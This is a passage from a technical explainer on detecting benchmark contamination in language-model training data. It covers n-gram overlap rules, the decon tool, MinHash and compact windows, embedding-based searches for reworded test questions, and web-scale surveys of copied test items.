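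The oldest rule simply looks for a shared n-gram. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, its developers filtered out training text that shared any 13-gram with a test question, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) recount in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. Later developers changed both the length of the n-gram and the amount of overlap they required. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, describe two of these later rules:

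- Google's developers counted a test question as contaminated for PaLM if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training text.
- For Llama 2, Meta's developers looked for an exact match of at least 10 tokens and then extended it as far as possible, allowing up to four mismatched tokens on the way. This allowance is the skip budget. A question's score is the share of its tokens that belong to such matches.

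The rules can disagree about the same page. Take the earlier 20-word question, "A train leaves at noon and travels 90 miles nonstop at 60 miles an hour. What time does it arrive?" Suppose one web page changes the speed to 45 miles an hour, and another changes both the speed and the distance. If each word counts as one token, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Speed changed | Speed and distance changed |
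|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared 13-gram | 0 of 8, no match | 0 of 8, no match |
| PaLM: over 70% of 8-grams | 5 of 13 (38%), no match | 1 of 13 (8%), no match |
| Llama 2: 10 exact tokens, then extend | whole question matches | no match |

On the first page, the first 11 words match exactly, which is enough for the Llama 2 rule to start. The changed speed counts as one of the four allowed mismatches, and the other eight words match. On the second page, the longest exact run is eight words, so the rule never starts and the allowed mismatches don't help. Singh and colleagues also tested a minimum of 8 tokens, which would at least find those eight words.

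PaLM's rule can miss a short question that differs from the training text by one word, because that word can eliminate eight 8-gram matches. A question needs at least 34 words to keep more than 70% of its 8-grams matched wherever the change falls.

The skip budget covers only replaced tokens. If a page leaves out "nonstop", every later word moves up one place, and a comparison that continues past the gap finds almost only mismatches. An added comma can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues note that the Llama 2 rule uses the budget to handle differences in formatting, whereas the GPT-3 and PaLM rules first convert the text to lowercase and delete punctuation.

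Accidental matches of short n-grams, each from a different web page, may also combine to cover most of a question that no page contains. Singh and colleagues mention "is to the left of the red ball", an 8-gram that comes from a set of spatial puzzles and could match any similar puzzle. They therefore proposed counting only the longest match.

For GPT-4, OpenAI switched from n-grams to checking three random 50-character strings from each test question. The 13-gram is still the default maximum in NVIDIA's data-cleaning software, according to the company's guide *Downstream Task Decontamination*.

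### Indexing the test questions instead of the corpus

A developer could look up every n-gram of every test question in an index such as infini-gram's, but building that index for a trillion tokens takes days and several terabytes of disk space. Ai2's free tool decon instead indexes the test questions, which fit easily in memory, and reads the corpus once.

The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a report on the open models from IFM, explains how the tool works:

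1. decon splits the test questions into n-grams, five tokens long by default, and records which questions contain each one.
2. It looks up n-grams from each training document in this index. A match serves as a seed.
3. It extends the seed token by token to find out how much of the question the document contains.
4. It scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Short questions have to match more closely than long ones.

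The developer sets a threshold, and decon reports or removes every document that scores above it. Weighting by rarity prevents many accidental matches, since a phrase such as "which of the following" adds little to the score.

The documentation for Ai2's *decon* gives an example from a 30-gigabyte collection of web pages. One page contains a 28-word physics question about a lens with a silvered face, without its capitals and punctuation. In the excerpt Ai2 quotes, two wrong options follow the question, both with a focal length of 20 cm, and then another problem begins. A model trained on that excerpt would have seen the question but not the correct answer, which is a concave mirror with a focal length of 10 cm.

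To account for this difference, decon stores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately. A document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. *Evaluation Dataset Management*, a guide to preparing tests for the tool, requires only the question. For multiple-choice tests, it recommends a separate entry for each option, including the wrong ones. MMLU has four options per question, so its 15,858 questions become 63,432 entries.

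In Ai2's example, decon took 39 seconds to build its index and 176 seconds to check 5.2 million documents. It flagged 1,851 of them, including 652 that overlapped with SciQ, a set of science exam questions. At the same speed, checking FineWeb-Edu's 6.7 terabytes would take about 11 hours.

This suits a developer, who has to process the whole corpus before training anyway. It is less convenient for an auditor who wants to add one more test, because the tool has to read the whole corpus again. A suffix array, once built, allows one more phrase to be checked in milliseconds.

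### MinHash

Other methods compare whole documents. Developers first used them to remove near-duplicates, such as two pages that advertise flights with the same sentences but different city names. Comparing every pair of documents is impractical in a large corpus, since even a million documents form about 500 billion pairs.

The methods treat each document as a set of n-grams and measure how much two sets overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams the sets share divided by the number that occur in either. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

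MinHash estimates this similarity from a short summary of each document, called a sketch. It uses hash functions, which turn text into numbers that look random but are always the same for the same text. To make a sketch, a program applies a hash function to every n-gram in the document and keeps only the smallest number, then repeats this with many different hash functions.

The probability that two documents have the same smallest hash value equals their Jaccard similarity. Each n-gram in the documents' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. If the n-gram with that value occurs in both documents, it gives both their smallest value; otherwise, their smallest values differ. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared n-grams divided by the size of the combined set. If two sketches agree on 80 of 100 values, the estimated similarity is 0.8.

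Comparing all pairs of sketches would still take too long, so the program divides each sketch into r bands of b values. It compares two documents further only if all the values in at least one band agree, and it can find such pairs by sorting the bands. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, the calculation runs as follows:

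1. The probability that all 20 values in one band agree is 0.8^20, or 0.0115.
2. The probability that a given band fails to agree is 1 − 0.0115, or 0.9885.
3. The probability that all 450 bands fail is 0.9885^450, or about 0.005.
4. The program therefore finds the pair with a probability of about 99.5%.

The probability falls steeply below that point:

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of finding the pair |
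|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 76% |
| 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.04% |

For each pair found this way, Lee and colleagues counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. They treated the pair as duplicates if this number was less than 20% of the longer document's length. By this standard, 3% of the documents in the web corpus C4 were near-duplicates, although C4's developers had already removed repeated text. Of the documents set aside for testing models, 4.6% had a near-duplicate in the part used for training.

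### Why short questions escape

Jaccard similarity works poorly on short text. "A train travels 90 miles at 60 miles an hour" has ten words and so eight trigrams (3-grams). Changing "90" to "75" replaces three of them. The two versions share five of the 11 trigrams that occur in either, so their similarity is 0.45. With the settings above, the probability of finding the pair is less than 1 in 10,000. In a 500-word document, the same change would leave a similarity of 0.99.

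Longer n-grams make this worse. Lee and colleagues used 5-grams, and if the fifth word of a ten-word phrase is changed, the two versions share only one of their 11 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.09. Their final check would accept this pair, because only one word in ten differs, but the pair would almost certainly never reach that check.

Even an exact copy goes undetected if it is a small part of a long document. A 20-word question has 18 trigrams. If a 500-word web page contains the question word for word, the page has 498 trigrams, so the similarity is 18/498, or about 0.04. The overlap rules and decon avoid this problem because they measure only how much of the question appears in the page.

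### Compact windows

MinHash can find a short question in a long page if the program compares the question with every passage in the page. But a 500-word page contains 125,250 passages, counting every possible start and end, so storing a sketch for each would be wasteful.

Neighboring passages usually have the same smallest hash value, since adding a word seldom changes it. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that groups such passages into compact windows. A compact window consists of a range of starting positions and a range of ending positions, and every passage that starts in the first range and ends in the second has the same smallest hash value.

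Take the text "a train leaves at noon" and treat each word as one item. Suppose a hash function gives the five words the values 7, 3, 9, 1 and 5. The text contains 15 passages, and five windows cover all of them:

| Passages | Start at word | End at word | Smallest value | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "at" | 1 to 4 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 8 |
| With "train" but not "at" | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
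| "a" | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| "leaves" | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| "noon" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If no word repeats, a text needs only one window per word, so the 500-word page needs 500 windows instead of 125,250 separate entries.

To search for a question, the program computes the question's smallest value under each hash function and looks up the windows with the same values. With ten hash functions and a minimum similarity of 0.8, it returns every passage that lies in matching windows for at least eight of the functions. The search finds every passage whose estimated similarity is high enough, but the estimate can be wrong.

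The index is still large because it needs windows for every hash function. Ten functions applied to FineWeb-Edu's 1.4 trillion tokens would produce about 14 trillion windows, unless the developers leave out very short passages.

Ordinary Jaccard similarity also weights every word equally. Zhang and colleagues compare "I read about Einstein in a book" with two other sentences. "I studied Einstein through a book" has nearly the same meaning, while "I roamed about in a castle" is unrelated. Each shares four of the nine distinct words in its pair with the first sentence, so both score 4/9, or 0.44.

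Their 2025 method, MonoActive, lets words have different weights. If words such as "I" and "about" have weights near zero, the similarity of the two Einstein sentences is about 0.5 and that of the unrelated pair is close to zero. The method's hashing makes a word with a high weight more likely to have the smallest hash value. It can also count repetitions of a word, which ordinary Jaccard similarity ignores.

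Repeated words require more windows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when a word's weight is the number of times it occurs, the average number of windows grows no faster than n + n log f, where n is the length of the text and f is the number of times its most common word occurs. They also prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. In their tests, MonoActive built its index up to 26 times as fast as AllAlign, an earlier method that counts repeated words, and the index was up to 30% smaller.

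Weights correct for common words, but they can't make "studied" match "read". Hashing shows only whether two items are identical, so a synonym counts as a complete mismatch.

### How developers cleaned their data in 2026

Reports on three projects from 2026 are detailed enough to compare current practice. The K2 Team ran decon on all the training data for its models, using seeds of eight tokens instead of five to require longer matches. It removed whole documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

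Contamination was rare by this measure. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, it affected at most 0.01% of documents. The highest rate, 0.026%, was in a set of worked examples for teaching models to reason. The team removed 88,625 documents from the 30 datasets it had finished cleaning. Those documents contained 197,149 matches with test questions. MMLU and a harder version of it, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. The team found none for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

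Most of the removed matches were close copies. About 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, which suggests that the threshold of 0.85 caught relatively few altered questions. The K2 Team also checked its data against 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports, so copies of questions from the other tests may still be in the training data.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, describe a set of programs for cleaning web text. They used the tool decon to compare about 62 million documents with nine tests. It flagged 243 documents, about 4 per million, which overlapped with 517 test questions, 322 of them from MMLU.

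This rate is much lower than in Ai2's example, where decon flagged 359 documents per million. The rates also differ for MMLU alone, at 54 per million in Ai2's example and 2 per million for FLUX, so the choice of tests doesn't fully explain the difference. The two collections contain different text, and the thresholds may also have differed, so a lower count doesn't by itself show that a corpus is cleaner.

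A later step in FLUX could also favor reworded test questions, which decon cannot detect because it checks for copied words. Gowtham and colleagues used two quality filters to choose which web pages to keep. They trained one to prefer pages close in meaning to the practice questions published with the same nine tests, so pages that reword a test question may score well on it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) presents a large model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Under one of its two rules, the team removed from the main training corpus any document that contained at least 30% of a test question's 13-grams. This rule is stricter than GPT-3's about what counts as a match, because one shared 13-gram is not enough for a long question. If a document copies a question of 31 tokens or more and changes any single token, it still contains over 30% of the question's 13-grams.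 The rule would still miss a copy of the 20-word train question with a different speed, because that change removes all eight 13-grams.

The tasks used later in training are separate items rather than long web pages. To find duplicates among them, the team used MinHash on sequences of seven characters, then computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair it found. The threshold for counting a pair as duplicates was 0.95 for two training tasks and 0.80 if one of the pair came from a test.

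Matching character sequences is less sensitive to small changes than matching word sequences. The original train question and the version with a new speed have a character similarity of 0.85, so this rule would flag the pair. With word trigrams, the similarity would be 0.71. If the distance also changes from 90 to 75 miles, the character similarity falls to 0.71 too, and the rule would no longer flag the pair.

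The K2 Team writes that its check will not detect paraphrased or translated test questions. The Reflection Team says its procedure, which it calls "a practical but imperfect control", cannot find these either, nor short questions inside much longer documents.

These gaps matter more as developers train on more machine-written text. About 10 trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, including rewritten documents, and the corpus also contains questions and answers machine-translated from English into nine other languages. If a test question was in the source text, its rewritten or translated version could go undetected by every check described here. Ettinger and colleagues used decon on the training data for Olmo 3, but researchers who later searched that data by meaning found many reworded test questions.

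## Searching by the meaning of whole passages

Auditors can use vector search to look for reworded or translated test questions, because it doesn't require a passage and a question to share words. An embedding model turns each corpus passage and each test question into a vector, and the auditor retrieves the passages whose vectors are nearest to each question's vector.

The passages nearest to a question may share only its topic, so a second step uses a language model to check whether each one poses the same task as the question. Checking every passage in a corpus this way would take far too much computation, so the first step narrows the search to a few candidates per question.

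### Rephrased test questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced this two-step method to catch reworded test questions. To produce examples, they had a language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each question, and try again if an n-gram check or another detector still recognized it. One question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." The rewrite begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and has similar changes throughout, so the two versions share no run of ten words.

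A model can learn a test from such rewrites. Training Llama 2 13B on a reworded copy of MMLU raised its score on the original questions from 54.8% to 85.9%. Doing the same with GSM8K raised its score on that test from 28.7% to 95.3%. These are extreme cases, because each training set contained a rewrite of nearly every question, and for MMLU the model trained on the set 16 times.

To compare detectors, the researchers made sets of 200 question pairs from three MMLU subjects. In each set, half the pairs were a question and its rewrite, and the other half were random pairs of questions. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the three subjects. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

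| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, standard model | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Embeddings with a language-model judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The multilingual model scored lowest, 0.11, on reworded US history questions, where it found only about 6 of the 100 rewrites. The researchers set the similarity threshold at 0.5 and note that no single threshold suits every subject. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses rewrites in sociology, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. The threshold matters much less with a judge, because the right passage only has to rank among the first few.

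However, random pairs are easy to reject. In a real corpus, most passages given to the judge resemble the question, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

The researchers also searched real training data. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of source code, they found rewrites of 31 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, OpenAI's Python programming test. The training questions published with MATH included rewrites of 79 of its 5,000 test questions. For example, one test question is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training question is how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model generated, contained rewrites of 21 HumanEval problems, probably by accident.

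### Embedding the training data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search on the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3. They looked for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test question in different words.

They took a random 1% of the pretraining mix, including a later, higher-quality part called Dolmino, and all the post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The post-training data has three sets: worked answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. The total was about 260 GB of text, of which the post-training data made up 4.4 GB.

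Embedding all this text took about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. At that speed, the full pretraining mix would take about 200 days on the same processors, which was beyond the researchers' budget. An auditor who keeps the vectors can later check another test by embedding only its questions.

The amount of computation required may also explain why some developers use this method only on post-training data. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a small model for robots and cars that they trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. They checked the pretraining text for shared 5-grams, but used embeddings and a judge only on the examples for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows.

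Spiesberger and colleagues searched for questions from four tests:

- MBPP, with 257 basic Python exercises
- CodeForces, with 468 problems from programming contests
- ZebraLogic, with 1,000 logic puzzles
- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries

For MBPP and CodeForces, they took 100 candidates per question from each of the five datasets, all drawn from the 0.1% of passages most similar to the question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

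The results show that cosine similarity alone is not enough to identify duplicates. Below a similarity of 0.35, fewer than 1% of the candidates were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A filter that removed everything above 0.8 would therefore delete some harmless text and leave many duplicates with lower scores.

The researchers tested the first judge on 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task. It was less reliable when the training problem was more general than the test question, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any group of non-duplicates.

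The researchers call their results lower bounds because, in this sample, the judge missed more real duplicates than it accepted false ones. This is safe for MBPP, where a few false duplicates would make little difference because they estimate that 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

It is less safe for CodeForces, where the researchers confirmed 1,150 pairs. Taking 500 candidates for each of 468 problems would make 234,000 pairs, so only about one in 200 was confirmed as a duplicate. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could produce that many by mistake. The first judge made no such errors on the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labeled sample, but 23 pairs are too few to measure so low a rate. The second judge presumably removed some false alarms.

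### Duplicates in pretraining and post-training data

The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The result depended heavily on how many candidates they checked, because the nearest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Yang and colleagues (2023) checked only the nearest passage in some searches, so they probably missed duplicates.

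These totals combine pretraining and post-training data. Both contained duplicates for both tests, but the published examples suggest that the duplicates entered the two kinds of data in different ways.

The examples from the pretraining sample look like ordinary code. One MBPP problem is to write a function that reverses the vowels in a string. Its duplicate is a Java program with a comment that dates it to 2018, three years before MBPP came out, so the programmer cannot have copied it from MBPP. Another problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function.

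The post-training examples are usually tasks with answers, like the test questions, and some clearly derive from the same source as the test. For example, in one CodeForces problem, a character called Tina shrinks a grid of zeros and ones, and the training version rewords the problem but keeps the character.

Even a close copy may come with a poor answer. For another contest problem, the training answer checks every substring of a text that can be 200,000 letters long. That could be about 20 billion substrings, which would take far too long in a contest.

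The clearest leak was in the post-training data. The reinforcement-learning set contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, and of about 70% of those with a grid of four by four or larger. Ai2 has since fixed this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think this was probably because it trained on the puzzles. An exact search would have found these copies, but only if the auditor had searched the post-training data.

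The researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries in either kind of data. The full pretraining mix is 100 times as large as the sample, so it probably contains duplicates of more CodeForces problems and could contain duplicates of some MuSR mysteries.

Ordinary decontamination would have missed most of the duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published rules to the pairs they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces or 0.3% for MBPP. These figures may slightly understate how well the rules work, because Ai2 had already removed some overlapping text from Olmo 3's data, which may have included the easiest copies to catch.

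### What a model gains from duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. They had language models reword the questions or, for MuSR, write new stories from the same or slightly altered clues. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked answers. The table shows scores on the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data.

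| Fine-tuning text | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0% to 87.9% | 53.6% | 28.4% to 36.8% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3% to 68.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, whether it was trained on exact copies or semantic duplicates. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the half used for training but by only 2.4 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised the two scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. The 7.2-point gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 3.4 points.

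On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates gave no clear benefit and sometimes lowered the score. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Similar texts that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on any test, so the researchers conclude that a shared topic doesn't explain the improvement. This comparison is weak for MuSR because even the nearest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4 and were not mysteries of the same kind. The quality of the worked answers also mattered. When the smaller model GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, MuSR scores reached about 82% instead of 86%.

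The researchers call it shallow generalization when gains extend to other questions in the same test but not to related tests. MuSR fits this description, since scores did not improve on True Detective, another set of mysteries. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show improvement. MBPP does not fit, because its semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

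A second experiment used a duplication rate that the researchers consider realistic. They had estimated that, for a given MBPP question, 40% of the most similar 0.1% of passages were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 passages overall. They therefore built a training set of 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. The table shows scores on the other 125 questions after ten passes through the data.

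| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the scores by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes. Part of the later gap arose because the score of the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

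The rate may well be unrealistic for MuSR. It comes from MBPP, whose basic exercises are common, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. With four duplicates of each of 125 questions, these mysteries also made up 5% of the training set.

Even for MBPP, the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. An appendix gives between tens and one hundred duplicates per problem in the entire dataset of about 350 million passages. Taken literally, that is more than 1,000 times rarer than 4 in 10,000, although that count may include only the pairs that the judges read. The experiment shows that practice on reworded questions can raise scores on the rest of a test, but not that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was too high.

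### When a common exercise counts as contamination

One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, for example turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The search matched it with code from Dolmino that does the same job by a different method. Programmers often need to flatten lists, so any large collection of code will include examples. A coding model would be worse without them, and most people would consider training on them part of learning to program.

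Spiesberger and colleagues count a duplicate as contamination regardless of where it came from. By their definition, a training text is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. In an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), they note that duplicates can arise when people independently invent similar examples. They are concerned with how people interpret the score, because a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems if its training data contained the same problem.

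They also discuss the objection that developers may want a model to practice every common task, and that such a model could be very useful even if it did poorly on unfamiliar ones. The researchers accept this goal as legitimate but think developers should state it openly. They add that a model's excellent performance on familiar kinds of problems may not mean it can solve new ones. They think benchmark gains are partly shallow but still real.

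In the IronLLM report, Yang and colleagues instead require a training example to match both the meaning of a test question and what the question tests, and they exclude "semantically related but independently constructed examples". The 2018 Java program would presumably not count. This definition is closer to the usual idea of a leaked exam, but it is hard to apply because a searcher can rarely tell where a text came from. The Java program had a date and the grid problem mentioned Tina, but most code has no such clues.

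The 2023 study of rephrased questions treated rewordings as contamination but left open whether a math problem with new numbers should count. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines contamination much more broadly, including solution fragments and discussions that point toward an answer.

The choice of definition greatly affects the results. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the CodeForces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs by type. Close restatements, paraphrases and translations, including translations into another programming language, made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the sampled MBPP pairs. The largest group, at 63% and 43%, was pairs of problems that have different statements but can be solved by the same algorithm.

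The judges' instructions were also looser than the definition. The second judge had to decide whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, and such insight may not be enough to solve it.

A duplicate rate of 100% for MBPP is therefore unsurprising. MBPP can show whether a model has learned basic programming exercises, but not how well it would handle a new kind of problem. The CodeForces figure is more troubling, since contest problems are meant to require some original thought, but it would probably be much lower if only reworded copies counted. Auditors could avoid much of this dispute by reporting reworded copies separately from problems that merely share an algorithm.

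## What searches have found of test questions in training data

Two published surveys have searched web text for test questions. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to look for exact copies of questions from 24 tests. Yoneda and colleagues adapted their procedure to soft search and applied it to seven tests. In the second survey, exact search flagged about one question in eight, and soft search added only about one in 70.

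### How the exact survey counts a match

Under the rule Liu describes, a program searches the corpus for every 50-character string in the question that starts at the beginning of a word. The question is "dirty" if at least 80% of these strings occur in the corpus, "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do, and "clean" if less than 20% do.

The earlier question about the train that leaves at noon is 98 characters long and contains ten such runs. All ten match on a page that copies the question exactly. If the page gives the speed as 45 miles an hour instead of 60, eight of the runs contain the changed number and only 20% still match, so the question drops from "dirty" to the bottom of the "suspicious" range. Changing the capitalization of a letter in the same place would have the same effect, because infini-gram mini compares bytes.

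The survey covered at most 1,000 items from each test and left out the answers, which are often too short to identify a question. For reading comprehension tests, it searched for the passages rather than the questions about them.

The table shows the percentage of dirty items in the Pile (text up to 2020), DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) and six monthly Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2025.

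| Test | Pile | DCLM-baseline | 2025 snapshots, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 to 13.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 5.5 | 16.2 | 5.4 to 7.4 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| AGIEval (entrance and licensing exams) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 to 9.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| AIME 2024 (math competition) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 to 40.0 |
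| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 to 74.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual GSM8K) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 to 72.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 to 8.2 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 to 11.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.3 | 31.7 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 to 30.2 |
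| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 4.4 |
| CoQA (reading passages) | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 to 33.0 |

The rate never exceeded 1% in the other eight tests, including HumanEval and HellaSwag. Liu's main table gives 5.0% for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, but the detailed counts list 4 questions out of 1,000, which matches the 0.4% in the survey's public bulletin.

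### Reading the highest rates

The abstract of the latest version gives 74.2% for GSM8K as its most striking result, and an earlier version led with 40% for SQuAD, but neither figure is typical of its test.

The GSM8K rate was 0.7% in the April 2025 snapshot, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. Another 21.0% of the questions were suspicious in May, leaving 48 of the 1,000 clean. The May rate is probably so high because that snapshot included one or a few pages that reproduce most of the test. Liu describes math tests, including GSM8K, as relatively clean, which fits the other snapshots but not May's.

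A SQuAD item counts as dirty if the corpus contains its passage. The passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus that includes Wikipedia articles or copies of them will contain many of the passages even if nobody has posted the questions. The 40% is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen the test questions.

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so its 40% is 12 questions. The survey found none of them in the two older corpora, which predate the competition. This is mildly reassuring about the method, since any match there would have been a coincidence.

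The rates for MMLU and ARC in DCLM-baseline matter more than those in a monthly snapshot, because DCLM-baseline is a filtered corpus made for training models, while a snapshot is unfiltered web text that no developer would use on its own. Liu attributes the higher rates in DCLM-baseline to its size and to its selection of high-quality pages from a decade of snapshots. A developer who combines many snapshots can collect copies of test questions that a single snapshot lacks, although filtering may remove some of them.

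The dirty rates also leave out partial matches. No question from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was dirty in any corpus, but 274 of the 880 were suspicious in the April snapshot. For HumanEval, 77 of 164 were suspicious in the June snapshot. Programming problems often share stock phrases about inputs and outputs, which could explain some of these matches. Others could be altered copies, but the survey did not examine them.

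### Answers and sources

A copied question helps a model less if the answer is missing, so Liu had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the dirty items from three of the corpora. For each item, the program found the 50-character run that was rarest in the corpus and showed the model one passage containing it, with 400 characters on either side.

| What the passage contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
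|---|---|---|---|
| Question and correct answer, as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

These shares could be too low, because many quiz pages print the answers at the end, beyond the 400 characters that GPT-4o mini read. They could also be too high, because a SQuAD passage always contains the answers to its questions, and reading passages make up about 28% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline by the rates in the first table. The model's instructions cover only question stems, so it is unclear how it classified passages.

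The false-alarm rate of 1% to 3% is low because few 50-character runs occur by chance. The false alarms were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated list of sentences.

Liu traced examples to four kinds of source:

- Some tests take their questions from the web. The AIME questions appear on a website for math competitors, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, uses reports that programmers had already posted.
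- People build new datasets or quizzes from old tests. Most of the GSM8K matches in the January snapshot came from a dataset that pairs the questions with faulty solutions, to test whether a model can spot the errors. The correct answers were missing.
- Papers, blog posts and software files quote questions as examples. Liu found a GPQA question in a blog post and an OpenbookQA question in a research paper.
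- A test question may coincide with one on an existing website, as with an MMLU question that also appears on a site of multiple-choice exercises.

Only some matches between test questions and training data come from someone copying the test. Others come from websites that had the questions first, and removing pages that mention a test by name would miss those websites.

The researchers also publish their results as a bulletin, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. Anyone can submit a test by uploading a file or naming a public dataset, and the results go in a separate community section. The researchers promise regular updates with new Common Crawl snapshots, but the bulletin's table still ends at June 2025, even though they have indexed the July 2025 snapshot. The table therefore doesn't cover tests published after June 2025, or copies of older tests that appeared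 on web pages after that date.

### What soft search added

Yoneda and colleagues searched the full FineWeb-Edu corpus for questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and ARC-Challenge. They used all 164 HumanEval problems and 400 random questions from each of the other benchmarks, 2,564 in total. Like Liu, they searched for the questions without their answers.

They kept the 80% rule but replaced the 50-character runs with pieces of ten tokens. In the soft search, a piece counts as found if the corpus contains a phrase with a similarity score of at least 0.60.

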